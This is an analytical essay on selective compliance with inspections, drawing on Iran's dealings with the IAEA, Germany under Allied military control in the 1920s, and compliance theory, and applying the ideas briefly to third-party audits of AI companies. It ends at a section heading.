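# Selective compliance with inspections and audits, from arms control to AI companies

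## What selective compliance is and who takes part in an inspection regime

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, worked at Iran's Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reported two months later that Iran had let them into no other facility. The enrichment plants that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025 stayed shut.

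Selective compliance means meeting some demands of an inspection regime while refusing, delaying or disputing others. An inspection regime is any standing arrangement under which outsiders examine a party's sites, records or systems to check whether it is meeting its obligations. The practice is at least a century old. Germany under Allied military control in the 1920s and Iraq under UN inspection in the 1990s both gave inspectors some of the access they sought and withheld the rest. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice when outside evaluators ask to test their models and examine their internal records. Partial cooperation is difficult for inspectors to handle because several governments often back the inspections, and access that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

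### Defiance, cheating and inability

Full defiance means refusing all inspection, but people disagree about whether the same conduct qualifies. On 9 September 2026, three days before inspectors arrived at Bushehr, the European Union said it was "gravely concerned by Iran's complete suspension of its cooperation", according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. Fakti.bg's *Iran Reports IAEA Inspection at Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant* quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as claiming that an inspection at Bushehr "proves that this regulated cooperation is continuing". Neither description fits well. Inspectors had also visited Bushehr in June, so cooperation had not stopped completely. But the reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, and a visit to it does not resolve the IAEA's concern about the stock enriched to 60%, which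 is close to weapons grade.

Selective compliance happens in the open, so inspectors know what they have been refused and can record it. A party that cheats in secret lets inspectors see what they ask for and hides the rest. The same party may do both. On 12 June 2025, before any bombs fell, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in non-compliance over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. That finding concerned uranium traces that Iran had failed to explain, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The dispute over access to the bombed sites is separate and came later.

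Honest inability is harder to identify, because a party that is unable to comply may give the same reasons as one that refuses. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the agency's board in September 2026 that "granting safe access to such facilities is materially impossible" after the strikes. His claim has some support. The IAEA (2025) decided for safety reasons to withdraw all its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran's law suspending cooperation followed on 2 July.

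But the plea of inability covers only part of what Iran withheld. Iran could report on the affected sites and their uranium without sending anyone into a collapsed tunnel, and the IAEA reminded it in November 2025 that it owed such a report. The agency also offered to review the design of a new enrichment plant at an office in Tehran instead of on site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that were not attacked in June 2025. Iran admitted inspectors to none of them in the three months before the agency issued that document in June 2026. Iran's own letter of February 2026 disputed its obligation as well as claiming inability, calling normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

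### The three roles

The inspected party is the state or company whose sites, records or systems outsiders examine. The inspectorate carries out the inspections and reports on them. The imposing parties are the states, regulators or other bodies that set the demands and can reward or punish the inspected party. They, rather than the inspectorate, decide how to respond to the reports.

The IAEA is the inspectorate in Iran's case. Its rights in a country come from a safeguards agreement, a treaty that a state without nuclear weapons concludes with the agency under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iran's agreement, in force since May 1974, obliges it to account for its nuclear material, to provide design information for its facilities (it has declared 22), and to let inspectors check both on site, so that the agency can establish that no declared material has been diverted from peaceful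 use. An additional protocol, which a state accepts separately, gives inspectors broader access to information and places. Without it, the IAEA will not offer credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities. A state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement by passing a law. After Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, insisted that the agreement remained in force as "the sole legally binding treaty" on the matter, according to UN News (2025).

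The inspectors cannot punish anybody. They report to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which can vote to find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The fifteen-member Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise the use of force. A resolution of that kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. An inspected party whose case reaches the Council can therefore avoid these measures if one permanent member is willing to veto them.

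Iran's case went through these stages in September 2026. On 1 September the IAEA reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". The United States, Britain, France and Germany then proposed a resolution to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and the Board passed it on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can each veto action by the Council, so the matter will probably stop there. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The inspectors had played much the same part when the Board reported Iran twenty years earlier, but that time the Council passed a series of sanctions resolutions because no permanent member vetoed them.

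A refusal also limits what inspectors can report. If they cannot enter a site, they cannot find a violation there and can only say that they do not know whether one occurred. In November 2026 the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, neither accusing Iran nor clearing it. The imposing parties have to decide how much to worry about such a gap, and they may disagree.

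An inspected party can gain by blurring the line between the people who inspect and the people who punish. Iran's mission in Vienna accused the IAEA of "politically influenced reporting", while the four Western sponsors praised its "professional, independent, and impartial work" in their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The sponsors need other governments to believe the agency's report, and Iran benefits if those governments see it as another move by its enemies.

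### AI evaluations and audits

An AI evaluation tests a model or system. Evaluators set it tasks and measure, for example, how far it can carry a cyberattack without human help, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. An audit also examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" systems are the most capable ones, no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information. They would read governance records, interview staff, and examine systems that the company uses only internally. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo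 Research, so they have a stake in the case for more auditing.

These roles apply imperfectly to AI. The developer is the inspected party and the outside evaluator is the inspectorate, but often nobody fills the third role. Brundage and colleagues write that developers that grant non-public access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An IAEA inspector deals with a state that owes access under a treaty. An AI evaluator more often depends on access the developer grants voluntarily, and a developer that withholds such access has broken no rule. The charge of selective compliance applies to an AI company only to the extent that a law, a contract or the company's own public promise requires something of it.

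Partial access can lead to wrong conclusions even when nobody has broken a promise. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. They also grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditors must take on the company's word. They say current practice reaches the first level at best. At the fourth, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company.

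### The forms it takes

A party can divide its cooperation along several lines, and real cases usually combine them.

- By site: in autumn 2025 inspectors returned to many of Iran's undamaged facilities, as Grossi told the Board in a statement that the IAEA (2025) published, but Iran kept the bombed ones closed. He said the following June that they could work only at places Tehran selected, according to Iran International's *US blocks Iraqi oil tankers over alleged Iran tolls*.
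- By subject: in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the rule (modified Code 3.1) that requires a state to hand over design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, though inspectors went on visiting the plants it already had.
- By period: until June 2025 Iran let inspectors measure its current uranium stock, while it left unexplained the traces that pointed to earlier work at undeclared sites.
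- By the inspector's nationality or employer: in autumn 1997 Iraq barred the Americans on UN inspection teams and told their colleagues that they could carry on.
- By what the inspectorate may publish: an AI company could let an evaluator test a model and then use its contract to hold back an unflattering result.
- By condition: Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA cannot demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it refuses to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

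The choice of inspector need not depend on nationality. Iran withdrew its approval of several individual IAEA inspectors and had not reversed the decision by June 2024, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). A company that pays for its own audit can get a similar result more quietly by hiring the firm it expects to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for this reason.

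Refusing access for certain periods can be just as hard to notice. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems change so often that a sound audit finding may mislead within days or weeks. By choosing when evaluators come, a developer also determines which version of the system they see.

A party can refuse inspections without saying no by attaching conditions to its consent. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September 2026 that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification", provided that it was part of a diplomatic agreement. Grossi said that month he had heard that Iran would not cooperate before "some agreement in the wider political negotiation", according to Mint. He could not meet that condition himself, because only governments can conclude the agreement Iran wanted. The Board had already rejected any conditions. Its November 2025 resolution, which 19 members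 supported and 12 abstained on, demanded that Iran comply "fully and without qualification", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

### Legitimate refusal and managed access

Inspectors are entitled only to what the regime covers, so a party that refuses a request beyond its scope has still complied in full. But the parties may disagree about the scope. Iran signed an additional protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force, and its safeguards agreement alone does not entitle the IAEA to the wider access the protocol would allow. The agency relies instead on Security Council and Board resolutions. In September 2026, Russia, China and Iran jointly said that the decision to report Iran to the Council "lacks a legal basis".

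Security is another reason to limit inspections. Inspectors learn where things are and how well a building protects them, which an enemy would also want to know. In autumn 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what inspectors learn confidential. On 4 September President Trump had said of a fortified mountain site near Natanz, "We may hit Pickaxe very soon." Even someone who distrusts Iran can see why it might hesitate to let inspectors in. The same worry applies to the written report that the IAEA wants, because an honest report would have to give the uranium's location.

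Companies have trade secrets to protect, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of how developers build and secure their systems are legitimately confidential. Giving an evaluator a full copy of a model would also create another copy that could be stolen.

The usual remedy is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and have the inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts by other means. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit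 team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Auditors could also publish a redacted report and give the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

The duty to offer a substitute is the most practical test of whether a party is refusing inspection to protect a secret or to avoid answering the inspectors' question. Iran accepted something close to managed access in September 2025, when it agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on inspection procedures that took its concerns into account. It declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed its resolution. A year later the agency was still proposing "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return, and Iran answered that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack. A party that wants only to keep a secret ought to accept some such arrangement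 or propose its own. If it rejects every version, it invites the suspicion that it is hiding the answer to the inspectors' question. That suspicion is reasonable in Iran's case but unproven, because a state that expects to be bombed again might refuse for that reason alone.

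## How partial cooperation could divide the parties that enforce

A government that opens one plant to inspectors and keeps another shut can divide other states without intending to. It may simply be allowing the inspections it minds least. But the states demanding access rarely want the same things to the same degree, so what it allows may reassure only some of them. They may then disagree about whether the remaining refusals justify sanctions or force. Political scientists have studied parts of this problem in research on alliances, treaty compliance and international organisations, mostly with other cases in mind.

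### Wedge strategies

A wedge strategy is an attempt to divide a coalition or stop one from forming. Timothy Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the wedge strategies likely to have significant effects rely on selective accommodation, in which a state uses concessions, compensation or other inducements to detach a potential adversary from the rest. In one of his cases, Britain tried to accommodate Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy still entered the war on Germany's side in 1940. In the other, Germany accommodated the Soviet Union in 1939, which kept Moscow out of any coalition to defend Poland.

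An inspected party only needs the state it accommodates to stay out of the contest or leave others to resist, not to change sides. Crawford includes both outcomes, called hiding and buck-passing, among the results that an expansionist power may aim for. One veto in the Security Council can stop sanctions, and any government can weaken them by enforcing them half-heartedly.

Inspectors who enter a plant usually report to all the parties that imposed the inspection. Selective accommodation is therefore selective here only in that those parties value the same concession differently. An outsider cannot tell from the concession alone whether it was a wedge, meant to divide those parties, or an ordinary concession. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as internal papers.

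A state can offer arms control as an inducement to divide its adversaries. The usual explanations for strategic arms agreements are that they make war less likely, save money or preserve a military advantage. Crawford and Vu (2021), in *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy*, add the motive of dividing adversaries and trace it through three landmark negotiations. A deal can change how threatening the state looks, how far its adversaries trust one another, and how far they believe one commitment will undermine another. An inspected state usually has less to offer than a great power negotiating over its missiles, but it can try to change the same beliefs. One government may come to see the state as a manageable risk while another still sees it as a danger.

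A state can also try to divide a coalition by threatening one of its members. Yasuhiro Izumikawa disputes Crawford's claim that rewards divide better than coercion, which Crawford thinks drives enemies closer together. Izumikawa argues that states usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat.

### Managing non-compliance or punishing it

Imposing parties may also disagree about what a partial refusal means. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break treaties wilfully, and that more often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the required changes take time. They treat these explanations as legal defences, so if the other parties accept one, there was strictly speaking no violation. They also say that a regime needs only an "acceptable" level of overall compliance, judged by the interests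 that the treaty protects. When several governments impose the regime, they may well set that level differently.

Chayes and Chayes accept that a state may act in bad faith, by testing how much its partners will tolerate or by keeping to the letter of a treaty and leaving others to argue about its spirit. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, which limited Soviet and American missiles, the United States promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. But in the agreement's early years, it put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them. Chayes and Chayes think both sides expected some probing of this kind during the Cold War.

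The remedies that follow from this view are consultation, technical and financial help, clearer rules and more transparency. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call its supporters the "managerial school". Downs and his colleagues accept that most states comply with most treaties and that punishment is rare, but they object that states choose which treaties to sign, so a good record may show only that states avoid demanding ones. They compare the supporters' reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestra's rehearsals. She counts wrong notes at concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, finds about as many in both, and decides that the cuts did no harm. She has not considered that her district's orchestra may now be playing easier music.

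Downs and colleagues measure the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their main example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty lowers both tariffs, but each country is tempted to cheat. If one does, both return to high tariffs for a time. The treaty holds if the cheating country would lose at least as much during that time as it gained by cheating. As the tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut requires two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

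Punishment also hurts the punisher in this model, because its own trade suffers while tariffs are high. If more demanding obligations require heavier punishment, and heavier punishment hurts the enforcers more, a coalition will tend to be most fragile when the inspected party has the most to give up.

Neither side has decisive evidence. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and they present the idea that states tend to comply as a useful assumption. Downs and colleagues show that many arms agreements required little. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, let each country increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues concede that the treaties which cut missiles and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War required deeper changes and had no provisions for enforcement. But they doubt how much those treaties prove,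 because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

The enforcement school seems to have the better case when inspections are imposed on an unwilling party, partly for a reason Chayes and Chayes give. They expect compliance because states negotiate treaties that reflect their interests, and they say that where violations are widespread, the treaty probably didn't reflect those interests. A defeated state may have little say in the disarmament terms it signs. Downs and colleagues also cite Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" to argue that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. Their example is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. American officials knew of or suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics inhibited them from responding.

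The managerial view still partly applies in these cases, because some refusals do come from confusion or inability. But selective compliance gives both schools evidence, which can divide a coalition. Even when two governments agree on every fact in an inspection report, one may propose more talks because some plants were opened, while the other proposes sanctions because others stayed closed.

### Several governments and one inspectorate

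Divided governments also find it harder to direct and protect the inspectors they share. Economists study how someone who delegates a task (the principal) can control the person who carries it out (the agent) when the agent knows more and wants something different. Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, applies this to international organisations, where many states oversee one bureaucracy. She draws on work that distinguishes a collective principal, whose members agree on one set of instructions, from multiple principals, who each make their own contract with the agent. The IAEA's Board is a collective principal, while an auditor that answered separately to two regulators would have multiple principals.

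When members of a collective principal disagree, they may be unable to agree on controls, which under some conditions gives the agent more freedom. That could help an inspectorate, since its staff can continue working while governments argue. But Kleine's main concern is that dissatisfied states then try to influence the bureaucracy from inside by placing their own nationals, affecting officials' careers or threatening to withhold money. Other states cannot see how far this goes and assume the worst, so they seek more influence themselves. An inspected party that objects to inspectors of one nationality appeals to the same suspicion.

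States can respond by watching one another. In the European Commission, from which Kleine takes her evidence, they have paired senior officials suspected of favouring one country with deputies who lean the other way. Watching requires money and staff, so large and wealthy states do more of it, while smaller ones tend to rely on existing oversight procedures. Kleine presents her evidence only as a test of plausibility, and the Commission is not an arms inspectorate. Her argument carries over to inspectorates because governments that lend them staff or intelligence may learn things their partners do not.

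Kleine also mentions that a state may "hide behind" the influence of another that wants much the same thing. This is a form of free-riding, and it affects monitoring too. Suppose keeping a close watch on a site costs 3 and the information is worth 2 to each of two governments. The information is worth 4 to them together, which is more than the watch costs, but neither will pay for it alone. A jointly funded inspectorate avoids this problem by splitting the cost, as long as both governments continue to think the information is worth their share.

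### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how one concession can stop joint enforcement. Two governments, A and B, demand three things of an inspected party: access to its declared plants, an account of its past work, and access to sites where they suspect secret work. These are worth 2, 3 and 5 to A, and 5, 2 and 2 to B, which worries mainly about the declared plants. Enforcement requires both governments and, if it goes ahead, secures whatever the inspected party still withholds. The burden of taking part is 4 for A and 5 for B, and each supports enforcement if the unmet demands are worth more to it than that burden.

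If the inspected party defies every demand, both governments enforce, because the demands are worth more to each government than the cost of enforcing them (10 against 4 for A, and 9 against 5 for B). Suppose the inspected party then opens its declared plants but concedes nothing else. The unmet demands are still worth 8 to A, which would go ahead, but only 4 to B, which is less than B's cost of 5. B withdraws and joint enforcement fails, so the inspected party avoids punishment by meeting the demand that mattered least to A.

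| What the inspected party concedes | Unmet value to A (cost 4) | Unmet value to B (cost 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | Both enforce |
| Declared plants | 8 | 4 | B withdraws |
| Past work | 7 | 7 | Both enforce |
| Suspected sites | 5 | 7 | Both enforce |
| Declared plants and past work | 5 | 2 | B withdraws |
| Declared plants and suspected sites | 3 | 2 | Neither enforces |
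| Past work and suspected sites | 2 | 5 | Neither enforces |

A government's margin is the total value of its demands minus what it would lose by enforcing them. It stops supporting enforcement once the inspected party has conceded demands worth at least that margin to it. B's margin is 4, so access to the declared plants, which is worth 5 to B, is enough to end its support. A's margin is 6, and no single demand is worth that much to A. The inspected party can therefore most easily get a government to stop supporting enforcement if that government has a small margin and cares mainly about one demand.

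The inspected party has a perverse incentive to open the declared plants and keep the suspected sites shut. It escapes enforcement if it does so, but would still face enforcement from both governments if it opened the suspected sites, the largest concession it could make to A. It may even divide the coalition by accident, without knowing the numbers, if it opens the declared plants simply because they are the easiest to open.

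If A can enforce alone at a cost of 7, the split no longer protects the inspected party. The unmet demands are worth 8 to A after the concession, so A acts without B. The United States made a similar choice in 2003, when it went to war with Iraq without the new Security Council resolution it had sought. The split still leaves A worse off, because it gains 1 by acting alone when it would have gained 4 with B's help. The inspected party can stop A as well by giving an account of its past work, which lowers the value of the unmet demands to 5.

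A's ability to act alone also tempts B to leave enforcement to A. Under full defiance A would act alone if it had to, since 10 exceeds 7. B would then gain 9 by staying out but only 4 by joining in. If B is confident that A will act, it may stay out even when the inspected party has conceded nothing. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised and does not involve every signatory, but such arrangements are vulnerable to this free-riding.

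The concession gains the inspected party nothing if A and B have bound themselves to treat the three demands as one package, because both then keep enforcing until that party has met all three. The IAEA Board's November 2025 demand for unqualified compliance from Iran was worded as a package, but it did not commit any government to a penalty.

A package is harder to keep than to announce, because once the declared plants are open, enforcing gains B 4 and loses it 5. B is therefore 1 worse off if it keeps its promise, and will keep it only if breaking it would lose B more than 1. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, analyses a similar problem for a single regulator who cannot promise to inspect. She can commit in advance to the standard she will impose if she skips an inspection that her own rules call for. She makes that standard so strict that the firm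 would refuse it and leave her with nothing, so inspecting becomes her best choice. The model has only one regulator and so no coalition to split, but the remedy suggests that a package might hold if each government arranged beforehand to be worse off if it dropped out.

Procedural rules can have a similar effect. Under the old world trade rules, as Downs and colleagues describe them, either party to a dispute could veto a panel's findings, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so that findings and permission to retaliate take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran used the same principle. Under such rules, a government satisfied by a concession can no longer block enforcement alone, though sanctions may still fail if it declines to apply them.

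Packages also have drawbacks. An inspected party that would have opened its declared plants in return for some relief has no reason to do so if it gets nothing until it has conceded everything. Packages can also commit the enforcers to a fight over something minor. If only the account of past work were missing, A would have to give up 4 to secure something worth 3 to it, and B would give up 5 for something worth 2, so the inspected party may doubt that they would go through with it.

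### The counterfactual test

Suppose B's cost of enforcing is 10 instead of 5 and everything else is unchanged. B would then not enforce even under full defiance, when the demands are worth 9 to it. If the inspected party opens its declared plants and B declines to enforce, an observer sees the same sequence as before, a concession followed by a refusal to act. But this time the concession did not divide the enforcing parties, because they would not have enforced jointly without it.

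The counterfactual test is whether the party that stopped supporting enforcement would have supported it under full defiance. If so, the concession changed that party's position. Otherwise, the imposing parties were already divided, and the concession only gave one of them an excuse to stop.

Nobody can observe how the enforcing governments would have acted if the inspected party had refused to cooperate at all, so any evidence that a concession divided them has to be indirect. A government's public explanation is weak evidence. A government that never meant to enforce has good reason to praise the inspected party's cooperation, which sounds better than admitting that sanctions would hurt its own firms. Its conduct while the inspected party was refusing everything is better evidence. If it voted for sanctions then and dropped them after the concession, the case that the concession caused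 the split is stronger. If the inspected party later withdraws the concession and the government still will not act, the case is weaker. Either comparison can mislead if what the government stood to lose by enforcing changed in the meantime.

The most common mistake is probably to see a successful wedge where there was none, because states are likely to try wedges where a coalition is already weak. *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024), a working paper on the years 1960 to 2010, finds that major powers gave more economic aid to a rival's ally when the ally's foreign-policy preferences were further from the rival's. The paper assumes that such aid was at least partly meant as a wedge, and it studies when states try wedges, not how often they succeed. If an ally breaks with its patron after taking the aid, their earlier disagreements may explain much of the break. Crawford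 sets a higher standard, saying that wedge strategies can produce alignments that are "otherwise unlikely to occur".

A yes-or-no test also misses differences of degree. If enforcing costs B 8, B supports enforcement under full defiance by a margin of 1, and a concession on any of the three demands is enough to end that support. The concession counts as a cause under this test, but B was so close to leaving that giving the inspected party's diplomacy most of the credit would be misleading.

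### What the example leaves out

In the example, A and B know exactly what the inspected party is withholding. Real governments usually do not, and a closed site may be empty. Suppose A and B each think there is an even chance that the refusals conceal anything that matters. Under full defiance, the unmet demands are then worth 5 to A and 4.5 to B. Enforcement costs A 4 and B 5, so A would still enforce but B would not, and the coalition would fail even though the inspected party had conceded nothing. Access can also divide the two governments. One may reasonably take a clean plant as a sign that the others are clean too, while its partner may reasonably suspect that the inspected party opened that plant because it was clean.

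The example also has only one round. Over several rounds, the inspected party could open its plants, wait for the coalition to dissolve and then shut them again. B should then rejoin, provided its costs have not risen. What the enforcers tolerate may also affect what the inspected party does later. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty limiting missile defences allowed such radars only along the edge of the country. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers partly blamed the earlier American failure to react to radars up to 400 kilometres inside the border. Repetition can also favour restraint, since a government that punishes every small breach may lose cooperation it will want later. The example also leaves out the option of declining the regime at the outset, which matters for AI developers because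 they might stay out of an agreement or join it and cheat.

Finally, the imposing parties may want things that no inspection can deliver. Suppose A also wants a new government in the inspected state and values that at 6. Even if the inspected party met all three demands, A would still favour enforcement, because 6 exceeds its cost of 4. Since the inspected party cannot satisfy A by complying, it has good reason to try to win over B instead, whether or not it is hiding anything. B may have outside interests too, such as trade that sanctions would interrupt, which raise its cost of enforcing. The inspected party can raise that cost further by offering B's companies new contracts, without giving inspectors any more access.

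## Germany under Allied military control, 1920–1927

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and dissolved its General Staff, the body that had planned Germany's campaigns. Germany could not have tanks, poison gas, submarines or an air force. It could make weapons only in factories the Allies approved, could not import or export weapons, and had to demolish its fortifications near the Rhine. The Allies set up inspectorates for land, sea and air. The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which dealt with the army, stayed until January 1927.

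Britain and France wanted different things from the commission before it began work. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner 1992) describes the bargaining at the Paris peace conference. France's prime minister refused to sign a treaty whose limits on German arms would expire, while Britain and the United States wanted foreign control to be temporary. Under their compromise, the inspectors would leave once Germany had disarmed, and the League of Nations could then order investigations by majority vote. Britain cared less about the German army than about the German fleet, and the armistice of November 1918 had already removed the threat from the fleet.

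### The commission and its powers

Article 205 of the treaty let inspectors go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. Article 208 required Germany to give them any documents they thought necessary. Germany also paid the commission's costs, which came to 21.8 million gold marks according to the notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*.

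The inspectors could not force Germany to comply. Germany carried out the destruction under their supervision, and if it refused, they could only appeal to their governments. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, also note that the commission supervised only the clauses that carried a deadline, about half of the military terms. The treaty left unclear who should check the rest, such as the permanent ban on importing arms.

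The commission's president, General Charles Nollet of France, put its strength at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. J. H. Morgan, a British general on the commission, thought this was far too few. After the US Senate rejected the treaty, French officers took the seats reserved for Americans. That gave France four of the nine votes, against two for Britain and one each for Italy, Belgium and Japan. The commission reported to the Conference of Ambassadors in Paris, which took military advice from a committee under Marshal Ferdinand Foch of France. Germany kept trying to bypass the commission and deal directly with the ambassadors until the Allies banned the practice in 1922.

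### What Germany destroyed and what it withheld

By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed 5,855,000 rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million shells and mines, 14.8 million grenades and 13,383 aircraft. Tanner takes these totals from the New York Times, not from the commission's records. The totals are large, but they don't show what share of its weapons Germany gave up. Germany had disposed of many weapons with no Allied officer present before the treaty took effect in January 1920, and the two sides never agreed on how many.

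Foch's committee nevertheless accepted in August 1921 that Germany had cut its army to 100,000, abolished conscription and destroyed the designated arms. Most of the remaining disputes concerned things that inspectors could not simply count:

- Records: the Allies wanted figures for the weapons Germany had held at the armistice, which they needed to check everything else.
- Police: Foch's committee thought the police too numerous and too much like a mobile army.
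- Factories: Germany delayed converting arms plants to civilian work. The British general in charge of armaments inspections, Francis Bingham, noted that practically the same machinery made sporting rifles and military ones.
- The General Staff: Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, preserved it by spreading its functions across several offices.

Germany had a case on some of these points. The treaty banned surplus "war material" without defining it, and Morgan wondered whether a field kitchen counted. But Germans also hid weapons and obstructed inspections. At one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns. German liaison officers, who were supposed to accompany the inspectors, sometimes failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry.

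The army also moved forbidden work abroad. In March 1922 it signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers for production in the Soviet Union, where Article 205 gave inspectors no right to go. Tanner writes that there were early signs of collusion with Moscow but that secrecy kept the inspectors from finding hard evidence. This seems sounder than Burns and Urquidi's conclusion, drawn from captured German documents, that the commission missed no important evasion, since they also report that the Allies did not know about the early Soviet arrangements.

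### Inability or bad faith

At a conference in San Remo in April 1920, the Allied leaders agreed that Germany was behind schedule but disagreed about why. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, "did not doubt the good faith" of the German government, and his Italian colleague Francesco Nitti thought it was more unable than unwilling to comply. Alexandre Millerand of France thought that Germany had lied and haggled before and after the war, and that talking to it again would achieve nothing.

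Britain therefore favoured direct talks and longer deadlines, while France favoured sanctions, a difference similar to that between the managerial and enforcement schools. France had already occupied Frankfurt and several other towns that month, after German troops entered the demilitarised zone to put down an uprising in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Britain and Italy dissociated themselves from the occupation.

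The inspectors disagreed about whether Germany was delaying disarmament on purpose. In June 1920 Bingham reported that the German government and people were "anxious to carry out the disarmament clauses quickly" and blamed disorder for the delays. The subcommission on fortifications thought German conduct was well calculated to cause delay. When Foch's committee drafted a protest accusing Germany of "bad faith", Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill".

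Foch was probably right about part of the German leadership. Tanner writes that the government was counting on a deliberate slowdown to make the Allies soften their terms. Such a plan, however, would have depended on outlasting the Allies rather than dividing them.

Britain could still support coercion. In May 1921, when Germany was also behind on its war reparations, Lloyd George joined an ultimatum threatening to occupy the Ruhr. Germany accepted, and by autumn it had carried out most of the disarmament terms.

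### The refusal of French and Belgian inspectors

French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr on 11 January 1923 over missed reparations, not over arms. Britain did not take part. Germany responded with passive resistance, which included refusing any inspection that involved French or Belgian officers. Burns and Urquidi count only three inspection visits in 1923, all without those officers. Britain then agreed not to conduct any more without them, and inspections stopped for the rest of the year.

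Germany therefore treated inspectors differently by nationality, as Iraq would in 1997. It is less clear that Germany meant to divide them. Passive resistance was a response to the occupation as a whole, and Germany had an obvious grievance against France and Belgium, whose troops were in the Ruhr.

If Germany's refusal was meant to divide the Allies, it failed. Britain opposed the occupation that had provoked the refusal, but it would not inspect alone. As a result, Germany now faced no inspections at all. If the British had continued, the Allies would have kept some view of German arms, but Germany would have learned that it could choose its inspectors.

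In 1923 the Allies also began requiring the commission's decisions to be unanimous, which gave the British officers a veto. Tanner links the change to British resentment of French dominance and says that the commission's work then slowed considerably. The German refusal had already stopped most of that work, so it is hard to tell how much the veto contributed to the slowdown.

Germany let inspectors back for two days in January 1924, assuming these visits would be the last. It later proposed that a new body with limited powers and "non-controversial" members carry out a final inspection. The Allies refused, and on 28 May they gave Germany thirty days to accept their demands. Édouard Herriot, who became French premier in June, and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, issued a more conciliatory statement, promising to withdraw the commission once Germany had met five outstanding demands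 from 1922. Germany agreed to a general inspection on the last day allowed.

### How much compliance was enough

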